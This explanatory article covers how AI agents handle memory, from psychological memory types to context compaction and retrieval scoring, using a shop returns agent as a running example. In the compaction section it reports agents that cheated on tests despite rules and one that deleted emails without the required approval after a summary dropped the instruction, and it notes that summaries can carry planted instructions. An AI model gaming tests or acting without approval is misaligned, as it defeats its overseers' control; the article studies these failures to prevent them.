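# How AI agents remember: working, episodic, semantic and procedural memory, and how experience is consolidated

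## What is memory for an AI agent, and why is it divided into four kinds?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. It reads text, takes an action such as querying a database or sending an email, reads the result and acts again. Its memory is the information from earlier steps, tasks and conversations that it can still use. Designers commonly sort this information into four kinds, using names from psychology. Working memory is the information immediately available to the agent for its current task. Episodic memory is a record of particular events, including their time and circumstances. Semantic memory consists of facts stored separately from the events in which the agent learned them. Procedural memory is knowledge of how to do things.

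Agents need such records because a language model by itself keeps none. The model reads text and computes probabilities for what comes next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers used to compute those probabilities, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, call language models "stateless", meaning that nothing persists from one call to the next. A chatbot can refer back to the start of a conversation only because the software around it resends the earlier messages with each new one. All of this has to fit into the context window, the text that a model can read at one time. Unless a program saves some of that text, the next session starts with none of it.

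Suppose an online kitchenware shop uses an agent to handle returns of damaged goods. (This expands on a customer-support example in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a survey by Du (2026).) In March a customer writes that a casserole dish arrived cracked. The agent looks up the order, asks for a photo and sends a replacement. That arrives cracked too, so the agent refunds the customer. In April a different customer reports a crack in the same model of dish. With no saved text, the agent will send a replacement in another flimsy box, whereas a note about the March case would give it a reason to offer a refund straight away.

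### The agent loop and the memory store

Du writes the loop as two equations:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; R(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\; x_t,\; a_t,\; o_t,\; r_t)$$

At step *t*, the agent receives an input *x*, such as a customer's message or the output of a tool. The function *R* retrieves records relevant to that input from the memory store *M*. The model π, with weights θ, turns the input, the retrieved records and the current goals *g* into an action *a*. The function *U* then creates the next step's store from the current store, the input, the action, the feedback *o* and any signal of success or failure *r*. The weights θ do not change between steps, so everything that changes with experience is in *M*.

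*U* can be as simple as adding a line to a file. According to Du, in a well-designed system it also merges duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes entries. The two equations affect each other because the agent's actions determine what enters the store, and the store shapes later actions. Du points out that a single bad write can therefore corrupt many later steps.

For *R*, the usual tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model computes embeddings so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The program embeds the new message, compares the result with the embeddings of the stored records and returns the nearest ones. A search for "My pot came broken" can then find "casserole dish arrived cracked", although the two share no important word. Du points out that this kind of store can be searched for what is most similar, but not for what caused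 what. The shop's agent would easily find other cracked dishes, but the warehouse's email about a change of packaging, which explains them, might not be close enough to the message to be returned.

*A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides memory into external stores (text records, indexes of embeddings, databases) and internal memory, which covers the model's weights and the temporary states it computes while it runs. The difference matters to whoever is responsible for the agent, because an employee of the shop can open a text record, see that it is wrong and delete it, but nobody can do the same with a belief spread over billions of weights. Developers can train experience into a model, but most of the designs that use the four-way scheme don't change the weights.

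Memory also differs from a long context window. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the techniques by the decisions each one requires. Long-context work tries to fit more text into one reading. Retrieval-augmented generation, which fetches documents to help a model answer a question, tries to find the right passage. Memory adds decisions about what to save, when to update it, how to settle conflicts and what to delete. A shop could paste a year of correspondence into a very large window without making any of these decisions.

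### The four kinds in psychology

Several people working on different problems developed the scheme piecemeal from the late 1960s on. Atkinson and Shiffrin (1968), in *Human Memory*, separated a short-term store from a long-term one, with a brief sensory store before both. Information that a person attends to passes from the senses into the short-term store, and some of it then reaches the long-term store, helped by what they called control processes, such as rehearsing a telephone number or linking it to something familiar. Wixted (2023), in *Atkinson and Shiffrin's (1968) influential model overshadowed their contemporary theory*, notes that they already described the short-term store as the subject's "working memory", and that they offered their account as a framework for building models, not as a finished theory.

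Their best evidence was a patient known as HM, who had lost large parts of the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue to surgery. HM could hold a string of digits in mind about as well as other people, but he could form almost no new lasting memories. A language model seems similar, because it has wide knowledge from before a certain date and a usable short-term span but retains nothing afterwards.

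Endel Tulving divided long-term memory into memory for events and memory for facts in a 1972 chapter, though he said the distinction was "not at all original". He recalled in 1987 that three conference papers had used "semantic memory" for something different from what psychologists had been studying since the 1880s, so the older subject needed its own name. He called it episodic memory and defined it as memory for personal events and their relations in time and space. He defined semantic memory as organised knowledge about words, concepts and their relations, and about rules and algorithms for manipulating them. Renoult and Rugg (2020), in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, add that he regarded the two as interdependent from the start.

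Procedural memory entered this classification through research on amnesia. In 1980 Neal Cohen and Larry Squire introduced the term "declarative memory" for the events and facts a person can recall and describe. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, review the evidence for distinguishing it from other kinds of memory. Patients with hippocampal damage do very poorly at learning arbitrary pairs of words, yet over several practice sessions they learn to trace a figure seen in a mirror or to read mirror-reversed print. Squire grouped spared abilities like these under the term "nondeclarative memory". The part of that group relevant to agents is skills, which are called procedural memory.

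### From Soar to language agents

Computer scientists had meanwhile been building the same divisions into software. A cognitive architecture is a program that models perception, memory and decision-making together, usually with production rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". A thermostat needs only a few such rules ("if the temperature is below 70 degrees and the furnace is off, turn on the furnace"). Soar, one of the best-known architectures, has all four kinds of memory. Its working memory holds recent perceptions, goals and intermediate results, its procedural memory holds the rules, its semantic memory holds facts, and its episodic memory holds sequences of past behaviour. In each cycle, Soar checks the rules against working memory, ranks the actions they propose and carries out the best one. It can also write new rules for itself. ACT-R, the architecture associated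 with the psychologist John Anderson, divides memory more coarsely, into a declarative memory for facts and a procedural memory for rules.

According to Sumers and colleagues, these systems went out of fashion in AI because they worked only in domains that a programmer could describe in logic, and because they needed many rules written in advance. A language model removes both obstacles, because it operates on ordinary text and has already learned a vast number of implicit rules for continuing it. Sumers and colleagues therefore kept the architecture but replaced the rule system with a language model, and called the result CoALA. A CoALA agent has a working memory and three long-term memories. It can act on the outside world, *retrieve* (copy from long-term into working memory), *reason* (use the model to rewrite working memory) or *learn* (write to long-term memory).

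Two of CoALA's definitions differ from what a psychologist might expect. Working memory in CoALA is a data structure that persists between calls to the model, and the program assembles each prompt from part of it. Many later writers, including Du, use the term more narrowly for whatever is in the context window, which is more convenient. Procedural memory in CoALA includes both the model's weights, as implicit know-how, and the agent's code and prompt templates, as explicit know-how. An agent can start with no episodes or facts, but it can't run until someone supplies its procedures.

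For the shop, the division might look like this:

| Kind | What it would hold | When it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Working | The April customer's message and photo, the order details, the step the agent has reached | At every step |
| Episodic | "12 March: casserole dish arrived cracked; replacement also cracked; refunded £45" | After each case |
| Semantic | "Customers have 30 days to report damage"; "This casserole dish often cracks in its standard box" | When the shop changes a policy, or when several cases point to the same fact |
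| Procedural | "Look up the order, ask for a photo, check the date, offer a replacement or a refund; pass claims over £200 to staff" | When staff or the agent revise the steps |

The shop's owner wrote the first of the two semantic entries, while the agent inferred the second from a handful of episodes. The second should be trusted only as far as those episodes support it, which is why designers care about provenance, the record of where a memory came from. The boundaries between kinds of memory are also not always clear. "Refund this dish, don't replace it" could be a fact about the dish or a step in a procedure, and Tulving's definition put rules under semantic memory.

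The label still has practical consequences. Sumers and colleagues warn that writing to procedural memory is "significantly riskier" than writing to episodic or semantic memory, since it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. For example, a wrong step in the returns procedure affects every customer who makes a return, while a wrong note about one order may mislead the agent in a few similar cases. Whether dividing memory into four kinds improves agents' performance is a separate question that has to be tested.

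### Why keep single events apart from general knowledge?

The best-developed argument for separate stores comes from neuroscience. In the complementary learning systems theory of McClelland and colleagues, the hippocampus quickly stores the particular combination of elements in an event. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes only a little with each experience and gradually picks up what many experiences have in common. The hippocampus replays stored events to the neocortex during rehearsal, reminiscence and sleep, and each replay slightly adjusts the neocortical connections. In this theory, consolidation is that slow transfer.

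Part of the evidence is that damage to the hippocampal system destroys recent memories and spares remote ones. In severe human cases, the memory loss reaches back fifteen years or more. In two experiments, rats performed at chance when the damage came within 24 hours of an experience, and much better when it came later. Older memories can therefore be stronger than recent ones after damage, which should never happen if memories simply faded from one store while a second copy stayed unchanged, so something must move or change in the meantime.

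McClelland and colleagues used a simulation to explain why a brain would have two memory systems. They trained a small neural network, designed by David Rumelhart, on simple statements about plants and animals. After 500 passes, it had grouped birds with birds and trees with trees. Then they taught it about penguins, which are birds but swim and cannot fly. When they presented the penguin facts repeatedly on their own, the network learned them fast but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that cannot fly. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old material, the network took much longer to learn them, but this did hardly any damage to what it had already learned.

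An earlier experiment by Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen had shown a more severe version, called catastrophic interference. People who learn a list of word pairs (locomotive–dishtowel) and then a second list with new partners (locomotive–banana) still recall more than half of the first list after mastering the second. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost almost all of the first list before it got any item on the second right.

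The trouble lies in the shared connections. A network generalises from robins to sparrows because both use overlapping sets of connections, and the overlap also lets a lesson about penguins disturb what the network has learned about robins. Researchers found ways to reduce the overlap, but those cost the network much of its ability to generalise. The remaining option is to learn slowly, and one of the learning rules that McClelland and colleagues discuss shows why:

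$$\Delta w_{ij} = \varepsilon\,(a_i a_j - w_{ij})$$

Here *w* is the strength of the connection between two units, *a* is each unit's activity, and ε is the learning rate, between 0 and 1. With ε = 1, every new experience replaces the connection's old value. With ε = 0.1, a single contrary case (where the product of the two activities is 0) lowers a connection of strength 1 only to 0.9, so the strength comes to reflect an average over many cases. A small ε therefore gives accurate general knowledge but is useless for remembering what happened this morning. The second store is needed because no single learning rate does both jobs.

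Some of this theory carries over to an agent with a text store, but less than its frequent citation suggests. Adding the April return to a file doesn't alter the March record, so catastrophic interference in the strict sense needn't arise. Something like it can occur if the agent keeps one general note and rewrites it after every case, because rewriting the whole note based on the latest return is the text equivalent of setting ε = 1. The theory suggests keeping the individual cases and changing the general note only as they accumulate. That is a reasonable design idea, but the simulations are not evidence that it works for text.

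### Two meanings of "hierarchical"

Papers on agent memory often describe a design as hierarchical, but the word has two unrelated meanings. One is a hierarchy of storage, as in an ordinary computer, with a small, fast memory above a large, slow disk. MemGPT, an early example, puts the context window at the top, with a searchable database of past exchanges and an archive indexed by embeddings below it. The agent moves records between these tiers as needed.

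The other is a hierarchy of abstraction. In Du's example, a user corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, which are three events. "The user prefers DD/MM/YYYY" is a fact one level up, and an instruction to format every report that way would be a rule.

Moving a record between tiers changes how quickly the agent can reach it but not its wording. Moving it up a level of abstraction rewrites it and always loses some detail, such as the dates, the circumstances, or perhaps the one occasion when the user wanted the other format. The two hierarchies vary independently, so the shop's agent might have the full March record in its context window while a general rule about casserole dishes sits unread in the archive. A claim that "hierarchical memory" helps an agent therefore means little unless the reader knows which hierarchy it refers to.

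### Where the human analogy stops

Han and colleagues use the psychological terms only as vocabulary, and they list the mistake each one invites. A retrieved episode is an engineered record rather than a recollection, and a long context window isn't durable memory. Turning events into facts can erase their source and hide disagreement between them. A saved procedure may preserve an unsafe shortcut that happened to work once. Compression and deletion are policies that people choose rather than counterparts of sleep.

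The psychologists' own work supports that caution. Tulving's review *Episodic Memory*, written some thirty years after he proposed the idea, describes how the concept had grown to involve a self, subjective time and "autonoetic" consciousness, roughly the awareness of having lived through the event oneself. The shop's March entry requires none of these. The popular pairing of the hippocampus with episodic memory and the neocortex with semantic memory is also too simple. McClelland and colleagues held that both facts and events depend on the hippocampus at first and can later settle in the neocortex. In their example, someone at a grandfather's birthday party watches Neil Armstrong step onto the moon. If replay keeps bringing back the broadcast without the party, the person ends up knowing what Armstrong said but not where they heard it.

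Of the four kinds of memory, procedural memory in agents least resembles its human counterpart. People can use a skill without recalling how they learned it, which is why amnesic patients can acquire new ones. An agent has to find and read its written returns procedure before acting on it, so the procedure is more like a recipe than a practised skill. The closer counterpart to human skill is in the model's weights, where the shop's staff cannot read or correct it.

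## How does an agent decide what to keep in view and what to write down?

An agent has to read its procedures, facts and past cases before it can use them, so they must share the limited space in its context window. Developers measure that space in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model splits text into. Fixed instructions and descriptions of the agent's tools take up some of it in every request. In a coding session simulated in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, the basic instructions alone use 4,200 of 200,000 tokens. The remaining space must hold the conversation, any retrieved records, the current plan and the result of every action so far.

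Suppose a café reports damage across twenty orders of crockery from the kitchenware shop. The shop's owner asks the agent to list the refunds owed but not to pay any until she has checked the list. The agent's context window holds 200,000 tokens. Its instructions, tools and notes and the café's messages take up 20,000, and each order it looks up, including delivery records and photos, adds 15,000. The window is full after twelve orders. According to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, the model's provider rejects a request that no longer fits, and the session stalls.

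A larger window postpones the problem. Anthropic offers several Claude models with windows of a million tokens, enough for all twenty orders. But models tend to perform worse as their input grows, even when it contains the relevant information. Developers call this context rot, and *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes it as a second, softer pressure that leads agents to shorten their context before they have to. Some designs keep bulky material out from the start. The agent described in *Building an internal agent* saves any user message or tool result over 10,000 tokens as a file and puts only the first 1,000 tokens in the model's context unless the model opens the rest.

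### MemGPT and Letta

When GPT-4 was released, it could read only 8,000 tokens at once. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) modelled its tiers of storage on the way an operating system moves data between fast memory and disk, and let the model itself decide what to move.

MemGPT divides the context window into three parts. The first contains read-only instructions that explain how the memory system works. The second is a fixed-size "working context", which the model can rewrite and which holds key facts about the user and the agent's own role. Despite its name, it is only part of the agent's working memory. The third part fills the remaining space with a queue of recent messages, starting with a summary of older ones. MemGPT also keeps two databases outside the window. Recall storage holds every message. Archival storage holds longer texts and anything else the model chooses to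 save, and the model can search it by similarity.

When the window is, say, 70% full, the program adds a warning to the queue. The model can then copy anything important into the working context or archival storage. It does this with a function call, which is output in a fixed format that names an operation and supplies the text to save. The program checks the call, runs it and returns the result or an error message. If the window fills, the program removes a batch of messages, perhaps half a window's worth, and writes a new summary from the old one and the removed messages. The removed messages stay in recall storage, where the model can search them a page at a time. The model can also trigger another run immediately, so it can search several times before answering the user.

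In the café's case, the warning would come after the eighth order, at 140,000 tokens. A careful agent would then copy "no refunds until the owner has checked the list" into the working context. If it didn't, the instruction would stay in view only if the next summary included it.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT with questions about details from earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32% correctly by itself and 93% with MemGPT. Alone, it had only a summary of those conversations, whereas MemGPT could search the full text, so the gap largely reflects what the summary left out. Access to the text wasn't always enough, because in a separate test on documents, MemGPT often stopped paging through search results before it had seen them all.

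Letta, MemGPT's successor, at first kept text in view as "memory blocks", labelled units of the context window. Its current system, described in Letta's *MemFS*, stores memory as a folder of text files under git, which programmers use to track changes to code. The program adds the top-level files to the prompt on every turn. It leaves out subfolders that have their own index, and the agent uses the names listed in the main index to decide which to open. By default, these files have no similarity index, and the agent finds notes with ordinary file search. A separate tool searches old messages.

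When the window still fills up, Letta by default summarises about the oldest 30% of messages, often with a cheaper model, and keeps the rest word for word, according to Letta's *Compaction (summarization)*. This makes sense for most of a conversation, but a user is likely to state conditions in the first message, as the café's owner did.

### What compaction loses

Compaction replaces a long conversation with a summary so that the same task can continue. It is easily confused with lasting memory because both involve writing something down. A compaction summary takes the place of earlier text within one session, and anything it omits is unavailable to the model in later steps unless the agent can fetch it from elsewhere. A lasting record stays in the memory store after the session ends, where an agent working on a different task can find it. For example, a list of the café's damaged plates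 helps the agent finish the claim but is of little use to the next customer.

*Beyond Compaction* (2026) objects that a summary keeps what the summarising model rates as important at the time, which may not be what the agent needs later. The agent also cannot detect an omission by reading the summary.

Compaction does little harm on many tests. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave models long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs, and triggered compaction at various points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction, scoring 0.38 on reproducing papers, compared with about 0.60 when compaction came later. Salle and colleagues attribute the good results to the tasks, in which the goal never changed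 and the agents' work was on disk, so the agents could reread most of what a summary left out.

But the summaries often left out rules. The program-rebuilding tasks had three rules against cheating, including a ban on internet access. These rules appeared only in the context window. The summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints, but on average the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth about two. Each summary was based on the one before, so a lost rule did not return. Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't explain why they started.

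Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries lost 6% of users' instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for approval before deleting any. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, when a message prompted it to continue, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. Restating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13.

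In Wang and colleagues' wider tests, summaries kept only 17% of constraints like this one, whereas summaries in the real coding sessions kept 81% of all user instructions. The 17% is probably too low for the strongest current models, because the tests mostly used smaller models and usually stated a constraint once, at the start of 100,000 tokens of other material. The 81% includes instructions about what to build, which survive best. Losing more than a third of the "don't touch this" instructions is still a serious problem for an agent that can issue refunds.

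Wang and colleagues' remedy was to stop relying on the summary for constraints. A separate extractor collected them and added them to the shortened context, and over 90% survived. (Summaries can also carry forward instructions that an attacker has planted.)

### Memory kept in plain files

An instruction in a file can survive compaction if the program rereads the file. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has two sets of such files. People write instructions in CLAUDE.md files, and the agent keeps its own notes, which Anthropic calls auto memory.

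| File | Who writes it | When it enters the context window |
|---|---|---|
| CLAUDE.md in the working folder and the folders above it | People | In full at every start |
| MEMORY.md, an index of the agent's notes | The agent | At every start, up to the first 200 lines or 25KB |
| Topic files, each holding one note | The agent | When the agent opens them |
| CLAUDE.md in subfolders | People | When the agent works on a file in that subfolder |
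| Rules for particular kinds of file | People | When the agent works on a matching file |

After compaction, Claude Code rereads the project's main CLAUDE.md and up to five recently changed files that the agent had been using. It summarizes subfolder instructions and file-specific rules with everything else, and reloads them in full only when the agent next works on a matching file. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation can't be reloaded this way because it isn't in a file, so Anthropic advises adding it to CLAUDE.md.

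Text that loads at every start uses space whether or not the task needs it. Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines per CLAUDE.md, partly because Claude follows longer ones less reliably. Text that loads on demand uses no space until it loads, but the agent has to realise when it needs a topic file. In the shop, "ask for a photo" belongs in a file that always loads, since it applies to every return. The history of the casserole dish's packaging can have its own file, with a name clear enough for the agent to recognise in the index.

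The model may fail to follow instructions in either kind of file, because it reads them as text. If claims over £200 must go to staff, the shop needs a check in the payment software as well as a line in the returns procedure.

### The write decision

Someone still has to choose what goes into the files, usually before knowing what will matter. In *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, Shen and Li (2026) measured how hard this is using text-based cooking games. After every step, a writer model rewrote a note of at most 128 tokens. A reader model then chose each action using only the note and its current surroundings. When the note contained the right facts, which took only about 47 tokens, the reader won nearly every game. When prompted models wrote the notes, it won at most 17% of games.

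To find out whether the small size of the note or the choice of contents was to blame, Shen and Li split the loss in two:

$$L_{\text{note}} - L_{\text{history}} = \underbrace{(L_{\text{hindsight}} - L_{\text{history}})}_{\text{budget loss}} + \underbrace{(L_{\text{note}} - L_{\text{hindsight}})}_{\text{write-time regret}}$$

Each *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability the reader assigns to the correct action, so lower is better. For the history term, the reader gets the full history. For the hindsight term, it gets the best of eight notes of the same size, written from the full history and selected with knowledge of the correct action. The budget loss was close to zero, so almost all of the loss was write-time regret. That regret averaged 0.61 when the relevant fact was one to four steps old and about 2 when it was at least ten steps old. A regret of 2 means the correct action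 gets roughly a seventh of the probability it would have had with the hindsight note.

With 256-token notes, a hand-written rule about which facts to keep raised the share of games won from 20% to 40% when the facts were needed soon, and from 2% to 22% when a 40-step walk came in between. But whoever wrote the rule knew what the games would require, and the models were small. Stronger models may choose better, but they can't know in advance which facts they will need either.

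**Saving everything** means the agent doesn't have to guess what it will need later, but it makes searching harder. Du warns that small talk and repeated confirmations crowd out useful results. In *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence*, Zahn and Chana (2026) stored 10 correct facts among 40 misleading ones written to resemble the questions. A model answered 13% of questions correctly when it used the whole store, and 100% when a filter let in only about 13 items, chosen mainly by the reputation of their sources. The test was small and artificial, and its reputation labels separated good sources from bad almost perfectly, unlike a real shop's records. On Wikipedia data the gain was smaller, from 85% to 98%.

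**Saving on a rule** usually means giving each event a score and keeping it if the score passes a threshold:

$$\text{Write}(e) = \mathbf{1}[\text{importance}(e) > \tau]$$

The right-hand side is 1, meaning "save", if the importance of event *e* exceeds the threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three ways to score importance: how improbable the event was according to the model, how large a reward or penalty came with it, or the model's own rating from 1 to 10. Each can miss important events. Scoring by surprise, for example, would save the first cracked casserole dish but might skip the tenth, when cracks are no longer surprising but the pattern matters most to the shop.

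The threshold should depend on how much harm a missed record would do. Du contrasts a medical agent, which must not miss a drug allergy, with a casual chatbot, where forgetting matters less. A single agent may also need more than one threshold. *When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026) finds that a confidence score can mean different things for different kinds of assertion. When it does, a separate threshold for each kind can keep more well-supported content. For example, the shop's agent might be equally confident about a customer's address and about why a dish broke, even though only the address came from someone who knew.

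**Letting the model choose** means no one has to anticipate every case. Claude Code's agent saves a note when it judges the information would be useful in a future conversation. It records the user's preferences and corrections, project decisions and places to find outside information, and skips what it could work out from the code. However, the model's choices are inconsistent. Letta advises users whose agents miss important information to tell them which kinds to store, which is itself a rule. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* also describes a background agent that gets a second chance to save information. It can review recent conversations after a set number of messages or at compaction, when more is known about how things turned out.

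A shop can combine these methods, because keeping a full log, filing a note and holding text in view are separate decisions. When the café's session overflows after the twelfth order, a sensible division would be:

| Material | What the agent does at the overflow | What remains next month |
|---|---|---|
| Returns procedure | Keeps it in view | A file that loads at every start |
| "No refunds until I've checked the list" | Copies it word for word into the fixed part of the window | Only the log, once the claim is closed |
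| Orders 1–10 | Summarises each as an order number, damage and amount owed | The full text in the log |
| Orders 11–12 | Keeps them word for word | The full text in the log |
| Warehouse email: "Old boxes used until 3 May" | Files a note with a link to the email | The note, which any later return can use |
| Thanks and repeated apologies | Drops them | Only the log |

The other choices still matter when an agent keeps a log. When Salle and colleagues saved the complete conversation to a file before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary, no model's scores clearly improved. An agent that no longer knows about the owner's condition has little reason to search the log for it, so the condition has to stay in view until she has checked the list.

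## How are past experiences stored and found again?

The shop's log may hold thousands of cases, but the agent has room to read only a few. A search picks those few, and how well it picks depends partly on what the program saved with each case.

### What an episodic record contains

Besides the time and circumstances of an event, Huang and colleagues include its outcome in an episodic record. A full record of the March return might have seven fields:

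| Field | Entry for the March return | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Casserole dish arrived cracked. Replacement also cracked. Refunded £45." | The text the model reads |
| Time | Parcels arrived 3 and 10 March; case closed 12 March; record last used 2 April | Putting events in order, filtering by date |
| Participants | The customer, the returns agent | Finding the same customer's other cases |
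| Task | Return of damaged goods, with the order number | Finding cases of the same type |
| Outcome | Replacement failed, refund accepted | Deciding whether to repeat the approach |
| Embedding | 1,536 numbers computed from the content | Searching by meaning |
| Provenance | "Summary by the agent", with links to the emails, photos and refund | Checking the record |

Many agents store fewer fields. Park, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, simulated a small town of 25 characters, each run by a language model. Each record in a character's memory held a short description of an event, the times the record was created and last retrieved, an importance rating and an embedding. Agents that work with images need more fields. *MementoGUI* (2026) describes an agent that operates software by looking at the screen. Its records include a summary of the task, the outcome, the key actions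 and cropped screenshots, with separate embeddings for the image and the goal.

Someone also has to decide where an episode ends. If the shop's program had closed the March case when the agent sent the replacement, the record would look like a success, and the second crack would be in a separate record with no link to the first.

Provenance is easy to leave out because the agent can work without it. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a typical agent log holds text without its source, its time or any indication of how much to trust it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends that the program save each record with its type of source, its author, the supporting evidence, any later changes, and whether the text is a copy, a summary or an inference. Without these details, anyone checking the record later can judge it only by its wording. "The courier dropped the parcel" could be the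 courier's admission, the customer's guess or the agent's own inference, and the shop should claim compensation only in the first case. The design in *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) links every episode to the message, tool call or document behind it, and links each summary to the episodes it condenses.

### Whole trajectories, single turns and summaries

A record can hold one message, a whole trajectory or anything in between. Du notes that small records are easy to match precisely but can break a chain of reasoning into meaningless pieces. For example, the message "Same as last time, please" is useless by itself. Large records keep the context but make the useful part harder to find.

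*Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compared three ways of storing conversations. It used LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about the details of ten conversations, each about 600 turns long. For every question, the model received the five records whose embeddings were most similar to the question's. It answered 78% correctly from raw excerpts of three turns each, 72% from facts that a model had extracted, and 70% from one-paragraph summaries of whole sessions. The raw excerpts also needed no processing by a model before storage. The test covered only one answering model, and its questions could ask about almost any detail, which puts summaries at a disadvantage.

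Where the program cuts the text also affects what a search finds. In *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?*, Wang, Ju and colleagues (2026) used 1,207 histories of agents operating a computer to test whether a search returned all the evidence needed for a question within 2,048 tokens. Cutting the histories at the boundaries of each tool call and its output, instead of every 512 tokens, raised the share of searches that did so by 19 percentage points. Part of this gain may come from leaving out the conversation messages, which never contained the evidence in this test.

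Answering a question about a past case is easier than using the case to do something new. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Retrieval*, gave an agent 2,391 tasks on websites, in office software and in everyday apps. They had built each task from one that an agent had already completed, usually changing details such as names, files or dates. The agent received one past case in one of three forms, or nothing:

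| What the agent received | Tasks completed | Tokens used per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38.4% | 15,200 |
| A summary written in advance | 47.9% | 8,100 |
| The whole trajectory | 51.6% | 18,400 |
| A note written for the new task | 62.3% | 9,400 |

A model read the old trajectory and the new request, then wrote a note listing the steps that still applied, the values to look up again, the conditions under which the old case was relevant and a final check. When the new task differed in many details, giving agents the whole trajectory raised success by only 2 points over no memory, while giving them the note raised it by 20. In those tasks, agents with the whole trajectory reused an outdated value 47% of the time, compared with 11% for agents with the note.

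Li and colleagues therefore recommend storing the full record but showing the agent a shorter version. Their tests favour memory in general, because nearly every task had a suitable past case to retrieve, whereas problems in a real shop are often new.

*MemTransfer* (2026) reports a related trade-off for agents that move through a physical space. Agents given a summary had a lower success rate from the original starting position than agents given a full trajectory or retrieved episodes, but their success rate changed less when they started from a new position. Increasing the number of demonstrations from one to four improved success with retrieved episodes by 14 points, presumably because one of the four was more likely to fit, but had only a modest effect with summaries.

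### Similarity retrieval

The usual measure of how close a record's embedding lies to the query's is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert m \rVert}$$

Here *q* is the query's embedding and *m* is a record's, both treated as vectors. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the vectors' lengths, so only direction matters. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If embeddings had just two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

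The program then sorts the records by similarity and returns the top *k*. If *k* is too small, the search may miss the right record, and if it is too large, irrelevant text fills the context window. Even in the best set-up that Yuan and colleagues tested, only 29% of the five returned records were relevant on average. Even so, the model had a relevant record and still answered wrongly on only 4–8% of all questions.

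Comparing the query with every record is practical when a store holds a few thousand records but slow when it holds many millions. Large stores use approximate nearest-neighbour search instead. One common method sorts the embeddings into clusters in advance, finds the clusters nearest the query and compares the query only with the records in them. This is much faster, but it can miss a close match in a neighbouring cluster that wasn't searched.

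### Recency and importance

Similarity says nothing about whether a record is recent or matters much. Park and colleagues wanted their characters to draw on both kinds of information, so they scored each record in a character's "memory stream", a running list of everything it had observed, planned or concluded:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_1 \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_2 \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_3 \cdot \text{relevance}$$

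Recency starts at 1 and falls by a factor of 0.995 for every simulated hour since the character last retrieved the record, so it halves in a little under six days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when the program saves the record. The prompt offers brushing one's teeth as an example of a 1 and a break-up as an example of a 10. Relevance is the cosine similarity to the current situation. The program rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

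$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Park and colleagues set all three weights α to 1 and put as many of the top records into the prompt as would fit.

Suppose the shop's agent uses this score when the April customer reports a cracked casserole dish, and its memory holds three records. Record A is the March return. Record B is a threat, received two hours ago, to sue over a shattered glass bowl. Record C is an old question about saucepan lids.

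| Record | Relevance | Importance | Hours since last use | Rescaled relevance | Rescaled importance | Rescaled recency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | 4 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.60 |
| B | 0.55 | 9 | 2 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.48 |
| C | 0.30 | 2 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Record B, about the lawsuit, scores much higher because two of the three terms don't depend on the question at all, and together they outweigh the one that does. If the agent has room for only one record, it will read about the lawsuit and miss the case that shows why it should refund the customer straight away.

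That is reasonable for characters in a simulated town. Park and colleagues were testing whether the characters behaved believably, and someone who has just been through a break-up ought to have it in mind all day. But an agent handling returns needs to find the matching case, even if it is old or dull.

Rescaling can also exaggerate small differences. If every record had a relevance between 0.78 and 0.82, the formula would still give the lowest a 0 and the highest a 1. The recency term favours records that the agent already uses, because each retrieval makes a record count as recent again, while the recency score of an unused record keeps falling.

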